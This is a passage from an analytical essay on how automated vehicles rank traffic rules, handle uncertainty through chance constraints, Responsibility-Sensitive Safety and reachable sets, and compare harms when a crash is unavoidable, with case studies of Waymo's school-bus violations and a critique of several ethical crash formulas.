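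ScenicRules is a benchmark for testing driving systems against ranked rules. Chang and colleagues formalised 19 rules, from avoiding collisions with vulnerable road users to limiting sideways acceleration. Because these rules have more than 10³⁵ possible orders, they sorted them into seven groups and ranked the groups, which have only 5,040 strict rankings. Safety-critical rules come first in the default ranking, followed by rules about road layout, such as staying on the correct side of the road. Progress and passenger comfort come last.

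They compared this ranking with the *Reasonable Crowd* dataset, in which people chose between pairs of trajectories in 92 scenarios. They left out progress and comfort because of limits in the data. The ranking matched the human preference 80.9% of the time, while an earlier rulebook matched it 78.4% of the time and a random forest, a statistical model trained on the data, 82.3%. Much higher scores are probably not possible, because the typical annotator agreed with the overall preference only about 84% of the time.

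When Chang and colleagues chose a separate ranking for each scenario, agreement rose to 86%. This supports their view that priorities depend on context, but it is weak evidence that the rankings would work in other scenarios, because they appear to have chosen and scored the rankings on the same ones. Some improvement was almost guaranteed with enough freedom to adjust the order.

In one of these scenarios, several pedestrians walk close to the car, and the default ranking favours a lane change to give them more room. Most annotators preferred the car to hold its course because the pedestrians had caused the problem. Chang and colleagues suggest that rules which distinguish between breaches by the car and breaches by others could prevent such mismatches.

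The definition of a rule can matter as much as its rank. By default, a car breaks the rule about staying on the correct side if any part of it crosses over. When Chang and colleagues counted only the car's centre point, the preferred trajectory changed in 69 pairs and agreement fell by about two percentage points. Changing how the software determines whether a nearby vehicle is in front or to one side altered only 23 preferences but changed the deciding rule 251 times. Two rulebooks can therefore lead to the same choice through different rules, which matters if a company has to explain a crash.

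The benchmark also contains 200 common traffic scenarios and 27 near-accidents, which Chang and colleagues reconstructed from Californian collision reports. They tested two fairly simple driving agents in simulation on 30 variations of each. A planner that follows a given path broke at least one rule in 77% to 99% of runs, depending on the type of scenario, and a trained model did so in 93% to 98%. Because the software searched for variations that would cause violations, and counted minor rule violations as well as crashes, these rates don't estimate how often self-driving cars fail. The results are more useful for showing how an agent fails. In one scenario, an oncoming vehicle turned across the car's path, and the car hit it in one run but in another swerved clear and left the drivable area.

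Chang and colleagues also describe two incidents on real roads. In Austin, a scooter rider fell in front of a Waymo car, which swerved into the next lane and nearly crossed into oncoming traffic. A Tesla entered the oncoming lane to avoid a large puddle. Chang and colleagues interpret the Waymo's swerve as ranking collision avoidance above lane keeping, and the Tesla's as ranking comfort above staying on the correct side of the road. But a car can behave as if it had a ranking even if nobody wrote one, particularly if its software learned to drive from data.

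### Scoring the reasons of those affected

*Assessing the Alignment of Automated Vehicle Decisions with Human Reasons* (Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues, 2025) evaluates a trajectory by how well it fits the reasons of the people it affects. This approach comes from the principle of meaningful human control, which requires that an automated system respond to the reasons of the relevant people and that somebody can be held responsible for what it does.

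Their example is based on a Tesla that stayed behind a cyclist because the road markings prohibited overtaking. In the simulation, the cyclist rides at 5 km/h on a two-lane rural road with a 30 km/h limit and no oncoming traffic. A policymaker wants the car to respect its lane, its driver wants to avoid delay, and the cyclist wants enough space and does not want a car following closely for long. Each trajectory *T* receives a score between 0 and 1 from each of them, averaged over time, and the total is

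$$S(T)=B(w)\sum_{i}w_i\,F_i(T)$$

Here *F*ᵢ is person *i*'s score and *w*ᵢ is that person's weight. The balance function *B* equals 1 when the weights are equal and falls to 0 if anyone's weight is 0. It is meant to stop the system from ignoring anybody.

The four options were overtaking with a small, medium or large gap, or staying behind. With equal weights, overtaking with a small gap scored highest and staying behind scored lowest. Small changes in the weights could abruptly change which option scored highest.

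The method makes the trade-offs visible, but the result is troubling because the weighted score lets the driver's time and the policymaker's concern for the lane outweigh the cyclist's safety. There was no oncoming traffic, so giving the cyclist more room would have endangered nobody. A rulebook that ranked clearance from cyclists above lane keeping would produce a wider pass, if it allowed overtaking at all. Chang and colleagues' default order ranks staying on the correct side above progress, so the car would stay behind the cyclist, much as the Tesla did.

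The balance function does not prevent this because it depends only on the weights. For any given set of weights, it multiplies every trajectory's score by the same number, so it cannot change which one is chosen. A designer can use it to spot lopsided weights, but a minimum passing distance would protect the cyclist more directly. Suryana and colleagues acknowledge that they have no principled way to set the weights, and that a police officer might see compliance as all or nothing, while their formula treats it as a matter of degree.

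### Rules that multiply and cases they miss

Censi and colleagues used about 15 rules in their production code. They estimated that covering all the traffic rules of Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, including rare ones such as "do not scare farm animals". Two hundred rules form 19,900 pairs, too many for anyone to rank one by one. Sorting them into about a dozen groups reduces this to 66 pairs of groups. But a group can contain rules that deserve different priorities in different situations. Chang and colleagues give the example of a car with weak brakes, for which keeping a safe distance matters more than usual.

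Developers can also start with a general rulebook and refine it for each country. Censi and colleagues prove that three kinds of refinement never reverse a strict preference between trajectories: ranking two previously unranked rules, merging rules of equal rank in a suitable way, and adding a new rule below all the others. A regulator could therefore approve a basic rulebook knowing that these refinements would preserve the rulebook's strict preferences.

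The guarantee does not cover the additions that matter most for safety. After the Cruise crash, an obvious new rule would be "do not move if someone may be under the car". This rule would have to rank above pulling over to the side of the road, near the top of the rulebook. It could then reverse decisions that developers had already tested, so they would need to test the whole rulebook again.

Until someone adds such a rule, the rulebook still always returns the least bad option among the outcomes it can score. If no rule scores dragging a person, a trajectory that does so can look perfectly compliant. Ranking the rules resolves conflicts between them but does not show when one is missing. Even a complete rulebook would need a way to score a breach that is only probable, such as hitting a pedestrian who may or may not be behind the van.

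## Following rules when the facts are uncertain

A rulebook scores a trajectory by what happens on it, but that is uncertain when a car approaches the parked van. If the top rule is "do not hit anyone", the car can guarantee compliance only by staying parked, because on every path past the van a pedestrian could step out too late for the car to stop.

### The freezing robot problem

Robots that move through crowds also face this difficulty, which roboticists call the freezing robot problem. *Human Robot Pacing Mismatch* (2024) quotes the original definition, in which the planner "decides that all forward paths are unsafe" and the robot stops or makes unnecessary manoeuvres.

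One cause is that predictions become less certain further into the future. The area a pedestrian might occupy in three seconds is much larger than the area they might occupy in one, and in a crowd these areas merge until they block every route. Better prediction only partly solves the problem. According to earlier research cited in *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018), even a robot that knew everyone's exact path could freeze if it had no model of cooperation. People make room for each other, and a robot that treats their paths as fixed will miss gaps that would open as it approached. A car merging into dense traffic has the same problem.

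*Human Robot Pacing Mismatch* treats a self-driving car that creeps across an intersection as a milder case of the same problem as a complete stop. It cites an experiment in which a robot's performance became three times worse at crowd densities where another robot had not yet frozen. *Frozone* (2020) describes a robot that predicts which pedestrians are likely to box it in and steers away from that area beforehand, without relying on their cooperation. A car has less freedom to do this because it has to stay on the road.

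### Limiting the probability of a breach

The simplest remedy is to replace "never" with "almost never". For each rule *r*, the planner accepts only trajectories that satisfy

$$P(\text{trajectory breaks rule } r)\le\varepsilon_r$$

Engineers call this a chance constraint. If *ε* is zero, the car freezes again, so someone has to choose a larger value. That person is deciding how much danger other people must put up with.

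For the cyclist whose predicted position has a standard deviation of half a metre, a limit of one in a thousand requires about 1.5 metres of room, and a limit of one in a million requires about 2.4 metres. A thousandfold drop in risk from less than a metre of extra room is implausible, because a curve fitted to ordinary riding is a poor guide to rare events, such as a cyclist hitting a pothole and falling sideways.

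Sampling possible futures doesn't solve the problem either. To be 95% confident that the probability of a collision is below *ε*, a planner needs about 3/*ε* independent samples with no collisions, which is three million for a limit of one in a million. Chen and colleagues' planner can test each option against only about 500 samples in a tenth of a second.

Even a limit that sounds strict can permit a lot of harm. Suppose a car passes one parked van per mile, and the limit on the chance of killing someone is one in a million for each pass. A car that always drove at this limit would kill an average of one person per million miles, which is 84 times the American death rate that Defant gives for 2024. Matching that rate would take a limit of one in 84 million, even if the car posed no other danger. The risk allowed also depends on whether the limit applies to each person or to everyone together.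 If a car passes 20 people at a bus stop and has an independent one in a thousand chance of hitting each, it has about a 2% chance of hitting somebody.

Geisslinger and colleagues limit risk instead of probability, so their limit reflects how badly someone would be hurt. A trajectory that exceeds their "maximum acceptable risk" is invalid. In their example, overtaking a group of cyclists exceeds the limit, so the car stays behind them. If no valid trajectory remains, the planner chooses among the invalid ones by risk alone, ignoring comfort and progress, until a valid option returns.

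They don't claim to know the right limit, but they point out that authorities already set limits implicitly, through speed limits and required safety distances. They ask how much risk society will accept in exchange for mobility. They take the safety of human drivers as a first indication, but expect the public to demand considerably more safety from self-driving cars.

In a rulebook, such a limit can serve as the threshold that lets lower-ranked rules have an effect, but the car then ignores differences in risk below the limit. For example, driving past the van at 30 km/h might have a one in 10 million chance of hitting someone, compared with one in 50 million at 20 km/h. With a limit of one in 5 million, both speeds comply, so the car drives at 30 km/h, saving a second or so at five times the risk. Geisslinger and colleagues avoid this by also including risk in the cost function, which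 requires choosing another weight.

### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

A different approach leaves out probabilities and limits what the car has to expect from other people. The best-known version is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which Shai Shalev-Shwartz, Shaked Shammah and Amnon Shashua of Mobileye, a company that makes driver-assistance systems, proposed in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). Any car can be hit through no fault of its own, like Goodall's car at the red light, but they argue that a car can be guaranteed never to cause a collision if "cause" is defined precisely.

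For one car following another, the definition is a minimum distance:

$$d_{\min}=\max\left\{0,\;v_r\rho+\tfrac12 a_{\max}\rho^2+\frac{(v_r+\rho\,a_{\max})^2}{2\,b_{\min}}-\frac{v_f^2}{2\,b_{\max}}\right\}$$

The rear car has speed *v*<sub>r</sub> and the front car has speed *v*<sub>f</sub>. The formula assumes that the front car suddenly brakes at *b*<sub>max</sub>, the hardest braking the rear car has to expect. The rear car takes *ρ* seconds to respond, accelerating at *a*<sub>max</sub> during that time in the worst case, and then brakes at *b*<sub>min</sub> or harder. The first two terms give the distance the rear car covers before it responds, and the third gives its braking distance. The last term subtracts the distance the front car covers while stopping.

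Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h). The response time is 0.5 seconds, the rear car may accelerate at 2 metres per second squared, it brakes at 4, and the front car brakes at 8. The safe distance is

$$20\times0.5+\tfrac12\times2\times0.5^2+\frac{21^2}{2\times4}-\frac{20^2}{2\times8}=10+0.25+55.1-25\approx40\text{ m}$$

This matches the common advice to stay two seconds behind the car in front. If the rear car brakes at 6 metres per second squared instead of 4, the third term falls to 36.75 and the safe distance to 22 metres. The safe distance therefore depends on the braking rate assumed for the rear car. A car that keeps 22 metres but brakes at only 4 metres per second squared on a wet road will hit the stopped car in front at about 44 km/h. The assumption about how the front car stops matters just as much. If that car hits a stationary lorry and stops almost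 instantly, the rear car needs about 65 metres.

RSS has similar definitions for cutting in, right of way and limited visibility. It also prescribes a response when a situation becomes unsafe. If another driver cuts in and leaves too short a gap, that driver is to blame, but the self-driving car still has to brake to restore a safe gap.

Where visibility is limited, the car may assume that a hidden road user won't exceed a reasonable speed. The parked van gives an idea of how much depends on that speed. Suppose a pedestrian needs *t* seconds to get from the edge of the van into the car's path. A car travelling at *v* can always either stop in time or get past first if its stopping distance is no more than *vt*, the distance it would cover before the pedestrian arrived. This gives

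$$v\rho+\frac{v^2}{2b}\le vt,\qquad\text{so}\qquad v\le 2b\,(t-\rho)$$

Let the car pass 2 metres from the van, respond in 0.5 seconds and brake at 8 metres per second squared. If pedestrians walk out at 1.5 metres per second, it may drive at up to 48 km/h. If they jog at 3 metres per second, it has to stay below 10 km/h. If they run at 4 metres per second, no speed is low enough, and the car freezes. (The calculation ignores the car's length, so someone could still run into its side.)

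### Reachable sets and a fallback

RSS needs a separate definition for each kind of situation. Pek, Manzinger, Koschi and Althoff (2020), in *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents*, use a more general calculation. For each road user, their software computes a reachable set, which contains every place the road user could reach within a given time while obeying traffic rules.

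For example, suppose a vehicle is travelling at 20 metres per second and can brake or accelerate at 8 metres per second squared. After one second, it will be between 16 and 24 metres further on. After two seconds, the range is 24 to 56 metres, four times as long. If the software assumes that the driver won't exceed a speed limit of 20 metres per second, the upper end falls to 40 metres, which halves the range and leaves the self-driving car more room to move.

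The method adds a safety layer to an ordinary planner. Before the car drives the next stretch of its intended trajectory, the software searches for a fallback that begins where that stretch ends, avoids every reachable set and brings the car to a safe state, such as standing still out of others' way. If it finds one, the car goes ahead. Otherwise, the car follows the fallback it had already verified. Pek and colleagues tested this on critical situations recorded in real urban traffic. The car executed only trajectories that passed the check, even when its main planner ignored other road users.

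Reachable sets ignore how likely each movement is. A planner that assumes other road users obey the law must keep clear of a lawful manoeuvre with a one in a billion chance, but may ignore an unlawful one with a one in ten chance. Uber's software in Tempe used a crude version of this assumption, because it did not account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. A planner can reduce this problem by dropping the assumption for anyone it detects breaking a rule, but it has to detect them in time.

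### Blame and injury

A car that never causes a collision can still hurt people. On 23 January 2026, a driverless Waymo car hit a child who ran from behind a double-parked SUV near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA, 2026), which opened an investigation, said this happened at drop-off time, with other children and a crossing guard nearby. Waymo reported minor injuries. Under RSS, whether the car was to blame could depend on how fast its designers thought a hidden child might reasonably run.

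Children are also the people least able to follow traffic rules. Germany's road traffic regulations therefore require drivers to slow down and be ready to brake around children, older people and people who need help, to rule out endangering them. A model based on lawful behaviour could include this duty by using larger reachable sets for these groups, if the perception software can identify them.

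Defenders of RSS can reply that no car could guarantee that nobody gets hurt, and that there would be no collisions if everyone followed RSS. A better reply is that RSS also requires a car to avoid a collision that someone else has caused, if it can do so without causing another. For example, a car following this rule can't hold its course and hit a jaywalker when the next lane is clear.

This last reply removes much of the objection, but it doesn't help when the only way to avoid a serious collision is to cause a minor one. The car would then hit the pedestrian rather than clip the oncoming car's wing mirror, as it would under a rulebook that ranks fault first. The limits on blame work better as a minimum standard. Designers could require a car to meet them and also limit the risk from behaviour that is unlawful but common, such as crossing outside a crosswalk.

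### Robotaxis and school buses

In the United States, drivers generally have to stop for a school bus, and stay stopped, while its red lights are flashing and its stop arm is extended. This is among the clearest traffic rules, but Waymo's robotaxis have repeatedly broken it.

NHTSA opened its first investigation in October 2025, after a media report about an incident in Atlanta on 22 September. A Waymo car approached a stopped school bus from a side street and stopped, then drove around the front of the bus and down its left side, passing close to children who were getting off (NHTSA, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025). In Austin, Texas, the school district documented 19 similar violations. In one, the car drove on while a student who had just crossed in front of it "was still in the road", according to a letter quoted by Michigan Public (2025).

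Waymo gave its explanation in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Waymo had designed its software to avoid obstructing priority vehicles, including school buses. The cars began to yield to the buses, but the software sometimes determined that the car might be in the way of the bus or another priority vehicle, and the car drove on to clear the path. This feature had caused no known violations of this kind before a release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted what others intended to do.

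In a rulebook, this would be an error in how the rules were ranked. The car acted as if keeping out of a bus's way ranked above staying stopped for it. The error had little effect until a mistaken prediction brought the two rules into conflict, so tests of the older software could easily have missed it. Waymo's updated software no longer prioritizes moving out of the way over remaining stationary for a bus with active signals. This resembles a change in the ranking, although the company doesn't describe its software as a rulebook.

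Waymo installed the update between 5 and 17 November 2025 and filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles on 10 December. It knew of 12 citations linked to the behaviour and no collisions. The company said it believed the changes had made its cars better than human drivers at handling school buses, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). But the Austin district reported further violations, bringing its count to 24 by mid-January 2026, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo driverless vehicles continue to illegally pass school buses*. The district asked Waymo to stop operating during the hours when students used the buses.

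One of the later incidents, on 12 January 2026, had a different cause. An empty Waymo car in Austin stopped for an oncoming school bus that was picking up students. It then sent a remote assistance agent in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still extended. This account comes from preliminary findings in NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

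Here the car seems to have applied the rule correctly to incorrect information. If the signals really had been off, it would have been free to go. Reordering the rules can't prevent this kind of failure, because the school bus rule applies only when the software classifies the signals as active.

Treating the agent's answer as evidence might have helped. Suppose the car was 90% sure that the signals were active, and that agents answer such questions correctly 98% of the time. (Both numbers are invented.) After a "No", the probability that the signals are active is still

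$$\frac{0.9\times0.02}{0.9\times0.02+0.1\times0.98}\approx0.16$$

Even if the car had started at 50%, the probability would be 2%, which is high when children may be crossing.

Other drivers' behaviour could also have been misleading. Four vehicles passed the bus after the Waymo stopped and before the agent replied, and another followed the Waymo past it. A planner that assumed everyone obeyed the law would have taken the first four as strong evidence that the signals were off. Assuming lawful behaviour is therefore risky both when a car infers facts from other people's movements and when it predicts those movements. Because these drivers passed the bus too, being better than human drivers at this task may not mean much.

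NHTSA is still investigating whether the November 2025 update was adequate and what caused the incidents that followed it, in a recall query covering 2,895 vehicles. Most of the incidents it identified happened after Waymo said the update was complete, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). NHTSA replaced its earlier evaluation with this query and has kept the total number of incidents confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026). Waymo says it has made significant improvements and has received no citations since March. The NTSB is separately investigating the Austin incidents.

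It isn't yet clear how many of the later incidents resemble the one in January. If many do, Waymo will need to change how certain a car must be before it moves off. It could require a very high degree of certainty around a stopped school bus without much risk of the car freezing, because the wait is usually only a minute or so and the bus will eventually retract its stop arm and drive away.

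## Comparing outcomes when a collision is unavoidable

If every trajectory exceeds the limits on risk or blame, a car can't use those limits to choose a trajectory and has to compare one crash with another. De Moura and colleagues give one of the most complete examples of how it could do this. Once their planner finds that a crash is unavoidable, it switches to one of three ethical formulas. The researchers don't recommend any of the three.

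### How the car detects a dilemma

The planner's penalties for coming too close to other road users are about ten times as large as those for breaking traffic rules, so the car will cross a solid line to avoid a collision. As it calculates the value of each state, the planner discards every action that causes a collision. If every action causes one, the state is "critical", and the planner uses an ethical formula to choose the action.

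A car that detected an unavoidable collision only at the last moment would have few options left, so the planner also works backwards from critical states. It marks an earlier state as critical if every action there leads to a collision or to another critical state. The ethical formula then uses the harms predicted for the later collision.

Whether a state counts as critical depends on how far ahead the planner looks, which was normally four steps, or two seconds. In one test, the car swerved to avoid pedestrians while another vehicle approached from the 80-metre mark. The manoeuvre took longer than the four steps the planner had computed, and the car ran out of safe options and hit the wall beyond the pavement. With a fifth step, the planner found a way through, so the short horizon had caused the crash. But because the planner considers 15 actions at every step, the extra step raised the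 computing time from 60.1 seconds to 802.4, and a real car has only a fraction of a second. De Moura and colleagues suggest examining only the most probable future states.

### Three formulas

Each formula starts from *h*ᵢ(*a*), the expected harm of action *a* to road user *i*. The contractarian formula has two steps. The first finds the action that spreads harm most equally, as measured by the standard deviation *σ*:

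$$a_0=\arg\min_a\ \sigma\big(h_1(a),\dots,h_n(a)\big)$$

The second looks for an action that reduces the largest harm without increasing anyone else's:

$$\min_a\ \max_i\, h_i(a)\qquad\text{subject to}\quad h_j(a)\le h_j(a_0)\ \text{for everyone else}$$

The contractarian formula follows Rawls's idea that an inequality is acceptable only if it benefits the worst-off. It is stricter than maximin. Suppose the most equal action causes harms of 3 and 5 to two people, and another causes harms of 4.5 and 2. Maximin selects the second action because its worst harm is lower. The contractarian formula rules it out because the first person's harm would rise from 3 to 4.5.

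The utilitarian formula chooses the action with the smallest total harm:

$$\min_a\ \sum_i h_i(a)$$

The egalitarian formula also adds up the harms, but multiplies each by the square of its distance from the average harm *h̄*:

$$\min_a\ \sum_i \big(h_i(a)-\bar h(a)\big)^2\,h_i(a)$$

### Two pedestrians and an oncoming car

In the simulation, two pedestrians suddenly step into the road, and the self-driving car swerves into the opposite lane to avoid them. De Moura and colleagues then create a dilemma by moving an oncoming vehicle directly in front of the car in a single time step. The car can hit the vehicle, the pedestrians or the barriers beyond the pavements.

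The car hits a pedestrian under all three formulas. Under the contractarian formula, it holds its speed and hits one at 4 metres per second (about 14 km/h). Under the utilitarian formula, it slows down, speeds up again to escape the oncoming vehicle and hits one at 3.1 metres per second. Under the egalitarian formula, it accelerates and hits one at 4.5 metres per second.

The main reason is that the simulation sets the vulnerability constant to 1 for everyone. A pedestrian's harm then depends only on the car's low speed, while a head-on crash adds the speed of the oncoming vehicle. The model also assumes that hitting a pedestrian does not harm the people in the car, whereas a head-on crash harms the occupants of both vehicles.

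The contractarian result depends heavily on the vulnerability setting. The table compares the action the car chose with the most equal of the braking actions. The last row doubles the vulnerability of pedestrians.

| Action | Self-driving car | First pedestrian | Oncoming car | Second pedestrian | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake | 3.49 | 0 | 6.76 | 0 | 2.81 |
| Hold speed (chosen) | 0.38 | 4.38 | 0.73 | 4.00 | 1.83 |
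| Hold speed, pedestrian vulnerability of 2 | 0.38 | 8.76 | 0.73 | 8.00 | 3.92 |

Braking becomes the most equal action at a vulnerability of about 1.47, so with a vulnerability of 2 the car hits the oncoming vehicle instead. The utilitarian choice is less sensitive to vulnerability. On the figures for that run, the car would still hit a pedestrian until vulnerability reached about 2.4.

It is tempting to read the three impact speeds as the effects of three ethical theories, but the published figures don't support this. De Moura and colleagues write that the car is in the same state whichever formula it uses. Yet the same action, braking while steering at 40 degrees per second in one direction, has different consequences in each table:

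| Table | Harm to first pedestrian | Harm to oncoming car |
|---|---|---|
| Contractarian | 0 | 6.94 |
| Utilitarian | 3.90 | 0.69 |
| Egalitarian | 3.34 | 7.20 |

They don't explain the discrepancy, and it matters more than the choice of formula. All three formulas pick the same action from those listed in the contractarian table, and they also agree with each other on the utilitarian table, so the difference between the two runs seems to come from the harm estimates rather than the ethical formulas.

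The formulas disagree only on the egalitarian table, where the egalitarian formula makes a choice that is hard to defend. It accelerates, although holding speed would be better for everyone:

| Action | Self-driving car | First pedestrian | Oncoming car | Second pedestrian | Egalitarian score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold speed | 0.39 | 4.69 | 0.74 | 0 | 50.00 |
| Accelerate (chosen) | 0.43 | 4.91 | 0.82 | 4.60 | 46.05 |

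Hitting the second pedestrian raises the average harm, which brings the first pedestrian's harm closer to the average. That harm then gets less than half its former weight, so the score falls. Critics of egalitarianism often object that it can favour "levelling down", making some people worse off for the sake of equality without benefiting anyone. This result is worse than levelling down because the harms also become less equal, with their standard deviation rising from 1.89 to 2.07. De Moura and colleagues acknowledge that the policy has worse consequences than the other two and suggest that another formulation might do better. At a minimum, the planner could first discard any action that is worse for everyone than some alternative.

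### Raising the lowest chance of survival

The philosopher Derek Leben applies Rawls more directly. His proposal, *A Rawlsian algorithm for autonomous vehicles* (2017), uses each person's chance of survival and works as follows:

1. For each action, find the person with the lowest chance of survival.
2. Choose the action for which that lowest chance is highest.
3. If actions tie, set the tied values aside and compare the next-lowest chances.
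4. If the actions still tie when no other values are left, choose between them at random.

Philosophical Disquisitions' *How to Build and Rawlsian Algorithm for Self-Driving Cars* (2017) gives an example with one passenger and four pedestrians. If the car brakes, it hits the pedestrians, who each have a 5% chance of survival. If it swerves, it hits a wall, and the passenger has a 1% chance. In either case, everyone else has a 99% chance. The algorithm brakes because the lowest chance of survival is then 5% rather than 1%. On average, 1.19 of the five people survive if the car brakes, compared with 3.97 if it swerves. If the pedestrians each had a 1% chance and the passenger had a 5% chance, the algorithm would swerve.

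Leben argues that self-interested people would choose this rule if they didn't know who they were going to be. In *Ethics for Robots*, Leben (2019) also argues that morality developed to make self-interested creatures cooperate, and that maximin solves that problem most effectively. Even if he is right about cooperation, he needs a further argument to show that the same rule suits a dilemma, where the people in danger have no opportunity to cooperate.

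Keeling rejects the algorithm, relying partly on a standard axiom of rational choice. If *A* is better than *B*, and *B* is better than *C*, then a gamble that gives *C* with a small enough probability, and otherwise gives *A*, should be better than *B*. Let *A* be a 99% chance of survival, *B* a 5% chance and *C* a 1% chance. Suppose there were a thousand pedestrians instead of four. A person who was equally likely to be anyone involved would have about a one in a thousand chance of being the passenger, so swerving would almost certainly give them *A*, and braking would almost certainly give them *B*. The algorithm would still brake, which would kill about 950 people on average instead of about 11.

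Even with four pedestrians, this person's overall chance of survival is 24% if the car brakes and 79% if it swerves. A self-interested person therefore seems to have little reason to agree to braking. Other contractarians have concluded that self-interested people would agree to minimise harm.

A defender of maximin can reply that people behind Rawls's veil of ignorance don't know the probabilities, so they can't do this calculation. But Leben justifies moving on to the next-lowest chance on the grounds that each person is equally likely to be the one who has it, and anyone who knows that can work out the 24% and the 79%.

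The rule for ties causes a different problem. Suppose that braking would leave each of four pedestrians with a 5% chance of survival, swerving would leave the passenger with a 5% chance, and everyone not endangered would have a 99% chance. If the algorithm sets aside every 5% chance, the two actions are still tied, and the car chooses at random between endangering one person and endangering four. The usual version of the rule, called leximin, sets aside one person at a time. The second-lowest chance is 5% if the car brakes and 99% if it swerves, so the car swerves.

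Leximin therefore spares the larger group whenever the lowest chances are exactly equal, but a difference of four percentage points can make it do the opposite. A car is unlikely to be able to estimate survival that precisely, and if it rounded its estimates, the size of the rounding step could determine who was likely to die. Rounding to the nearest 10% would turn the two figures into 10% and 0%, and the car would brake, whereas rounding to the nearest 20% would turn both into 0%, and it would swerve.

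According to Philosophical Disquisitions, Leben replies to the general complaint about counterintuitive results by pointing out that any moral rule produces some if a machine follows it consistently. This is a fair reason not to reject a theory because of one strange case, but it applies equally to every theory, so it gives no reason to prefer maximin to minimising expected deaths.

### Claims of different strength

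*Ethical Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (Evans, de Moura and colleagues, 2020) proposes a framework called Ethical Valence Theory. Every road user has a claim not to be harmed, and the claim is stronger the worse their injuries would be. Each also has a "valence", a rank that reflects how acceptable the public would find it to protect them. A "moral profile" then determines how the car balances the people inside it against those outside. The framework is meant to help regulators explore the effects of different settings, and the settings in the paper are only illustrations.

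The example ranking puts young pedestrians first, followed by old pedestrians, young vehicle occupants, old vehicle occupants, adult pedestrians and adult vehicle occupants. This order draws on surveys of Western preferences. It would conflict with bans on weighing personal traits, but a ranking could instead use only the type of road user.

A profile called "risk-averse altruism" protects the highest-ranked road user unless this would put the car's passengers at severe risk. Let *A*ₛ be the set of actions that keep the passengers' risk below the limit. The car chooses

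$$a^*=\begin{cases}\arg\min_{a\in A_s} h_{\text{top}}(a) & \text{if } A_s \text{ is not empty}\\[4pt] \arg\min_{a} h_{\text{car}}(a) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

where *h*<sub>top</sub> is the expected harm to the highest-ranked road user and *h*<sub>car</sub> is the expected harm to the passengers, which also breaks ties. "Threshold egoism" is the reverse. It protects the passengers unless this would put a higher-ranked road user at severe risk. A risk counts as severe at roughly the speed where the probability of serious injury reaches 10%. That is 6.94 metres per second for a pedestrian and 7.78 for a frontal crash between vehicles.

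Evans and colleagues test the profiles on a car carrying a young person and two adults. It can hit a young pedestrian, a wall, or an oncoming car with a young person and an old person inside.

| Starting speed | Harm to passengers: oncoming car | Harm to passengers: pedestrian | Harm to passengers: wall | Risk-averse altruism | Threshold egoism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 54 km/h | 7.02 | 2.46 | 12.64 | Hits the pedestrian | Hits the wall |
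| 27 km/h | 4.08 | 1.12 | 4.86 | Hits the wall | Hits the pedestrian |

At the higher speed, the "altruist" car runs over a child and the "egoist" car sacrifices its passengers. This happens because each profile abandons its priority once the side it doesn't favor is in severe danger. Either rule sounds like a reasonable compromise when only one side is in severe danger, but when both are, it produces the opposite of what the profile's name suggests.

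The altruist's choice at the lower speed also depends on how the limit is applied. Evans and colleagues rule out hitting the oncoming car because the closing speed would be 14.9 metres per second. But their written algorithm tests the change in the self-driving car's own velocity, which would be only about 5.1 metres per second, within the limit. The young pedestrian's expected harm is the same whether the car hits the wall or the oncoming vehicle, and the tie-break favours the crash that is gentler on the passengers. Software that followed the algorithm as written would therefore hit the oncoming car. The expected harm to the two people in that car is 9.76, but the algorithm leaves this out because neither of them is the highest-ranked road user.

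The theory also offers a way to set the vulnerability constant that de Moura and colleagues had left at 1:

$$c_{\text{vul}}=\frac{1}{1-P}$$

Here *P* is the probability of serious injury. A vulnerability constant of 2, which was enough to reverse the contractarian result, would require a *P* of 50%. For a pedestrian hit at 4 metres per second, *P* is well below the 10% limit, so the constant would be less than 1.11 and the contractarian car would still hit the pedestrians.

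But this is evidence about the formula as much as about the earlier result. A person with a 9% chance of serious injury gets a constant of 1.10, only slightly higher than the 1.01 for a person with a 1% chance. In the worked example, the constant is still about 1.11 even for the pedestrian hit at 14.1 metres per second (51 km/h). The model assigns a harm of 15.7 to the child and 15.8 to passengers who hit the wall at almost the same speed, as if the car's body gave them no protection.

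Evans and colleagues defend some partiality towards passengers, who may see the car as acting on their behalf and expect it to protect them and their families. A parent who drives may also put their children first. But a manufacturer that sells thousands of cars with the same setting sets a policy for everyone on the road, including people who never agreed to it. Passengers' expectation of protection is also weaker evidence of a moral claim if it exists mainly because buyers want to be protected.

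### The driver who wears a seat belt

Furey and Hill (2020), in *MIT's moral machine project is a psychological roadblock to self-driving cars*, describe a self-driving car that can't stop. It can stay on course and hit a vehicle whose passenger isn't wearing a seat belt, or divert and hit one whose passenger is. The belted passenger is more likely to survive, so a car that maximises the number of lives saved will divert. Furey and Hill think this seems immoral, because it matters whether a car's behaviour encourages recklessness.

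Maximin also penalises people who take precautions, since it favours whoever is most likely to die. Leben replies that dilemmas are rare and precautions help in all other circumstances, so nobody has much reason to give them up. This is convincing about incentives, because hardly anyone would unbuckle their seat belt for a slight advantage in a crash that will probably never happen. But it doesn't answer the complaint that penalising careful people is unfair.

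The example is ambiguous because hitting the person with the seat belt requires the car to turn towards them. A better test would also include the opposite case, in which the car hits the belted passenger if it stays on course and the unbelted one if it diverts. If people thought the car should stay on course in both cases, they would be objecting to diverting rather than to penalising caution.

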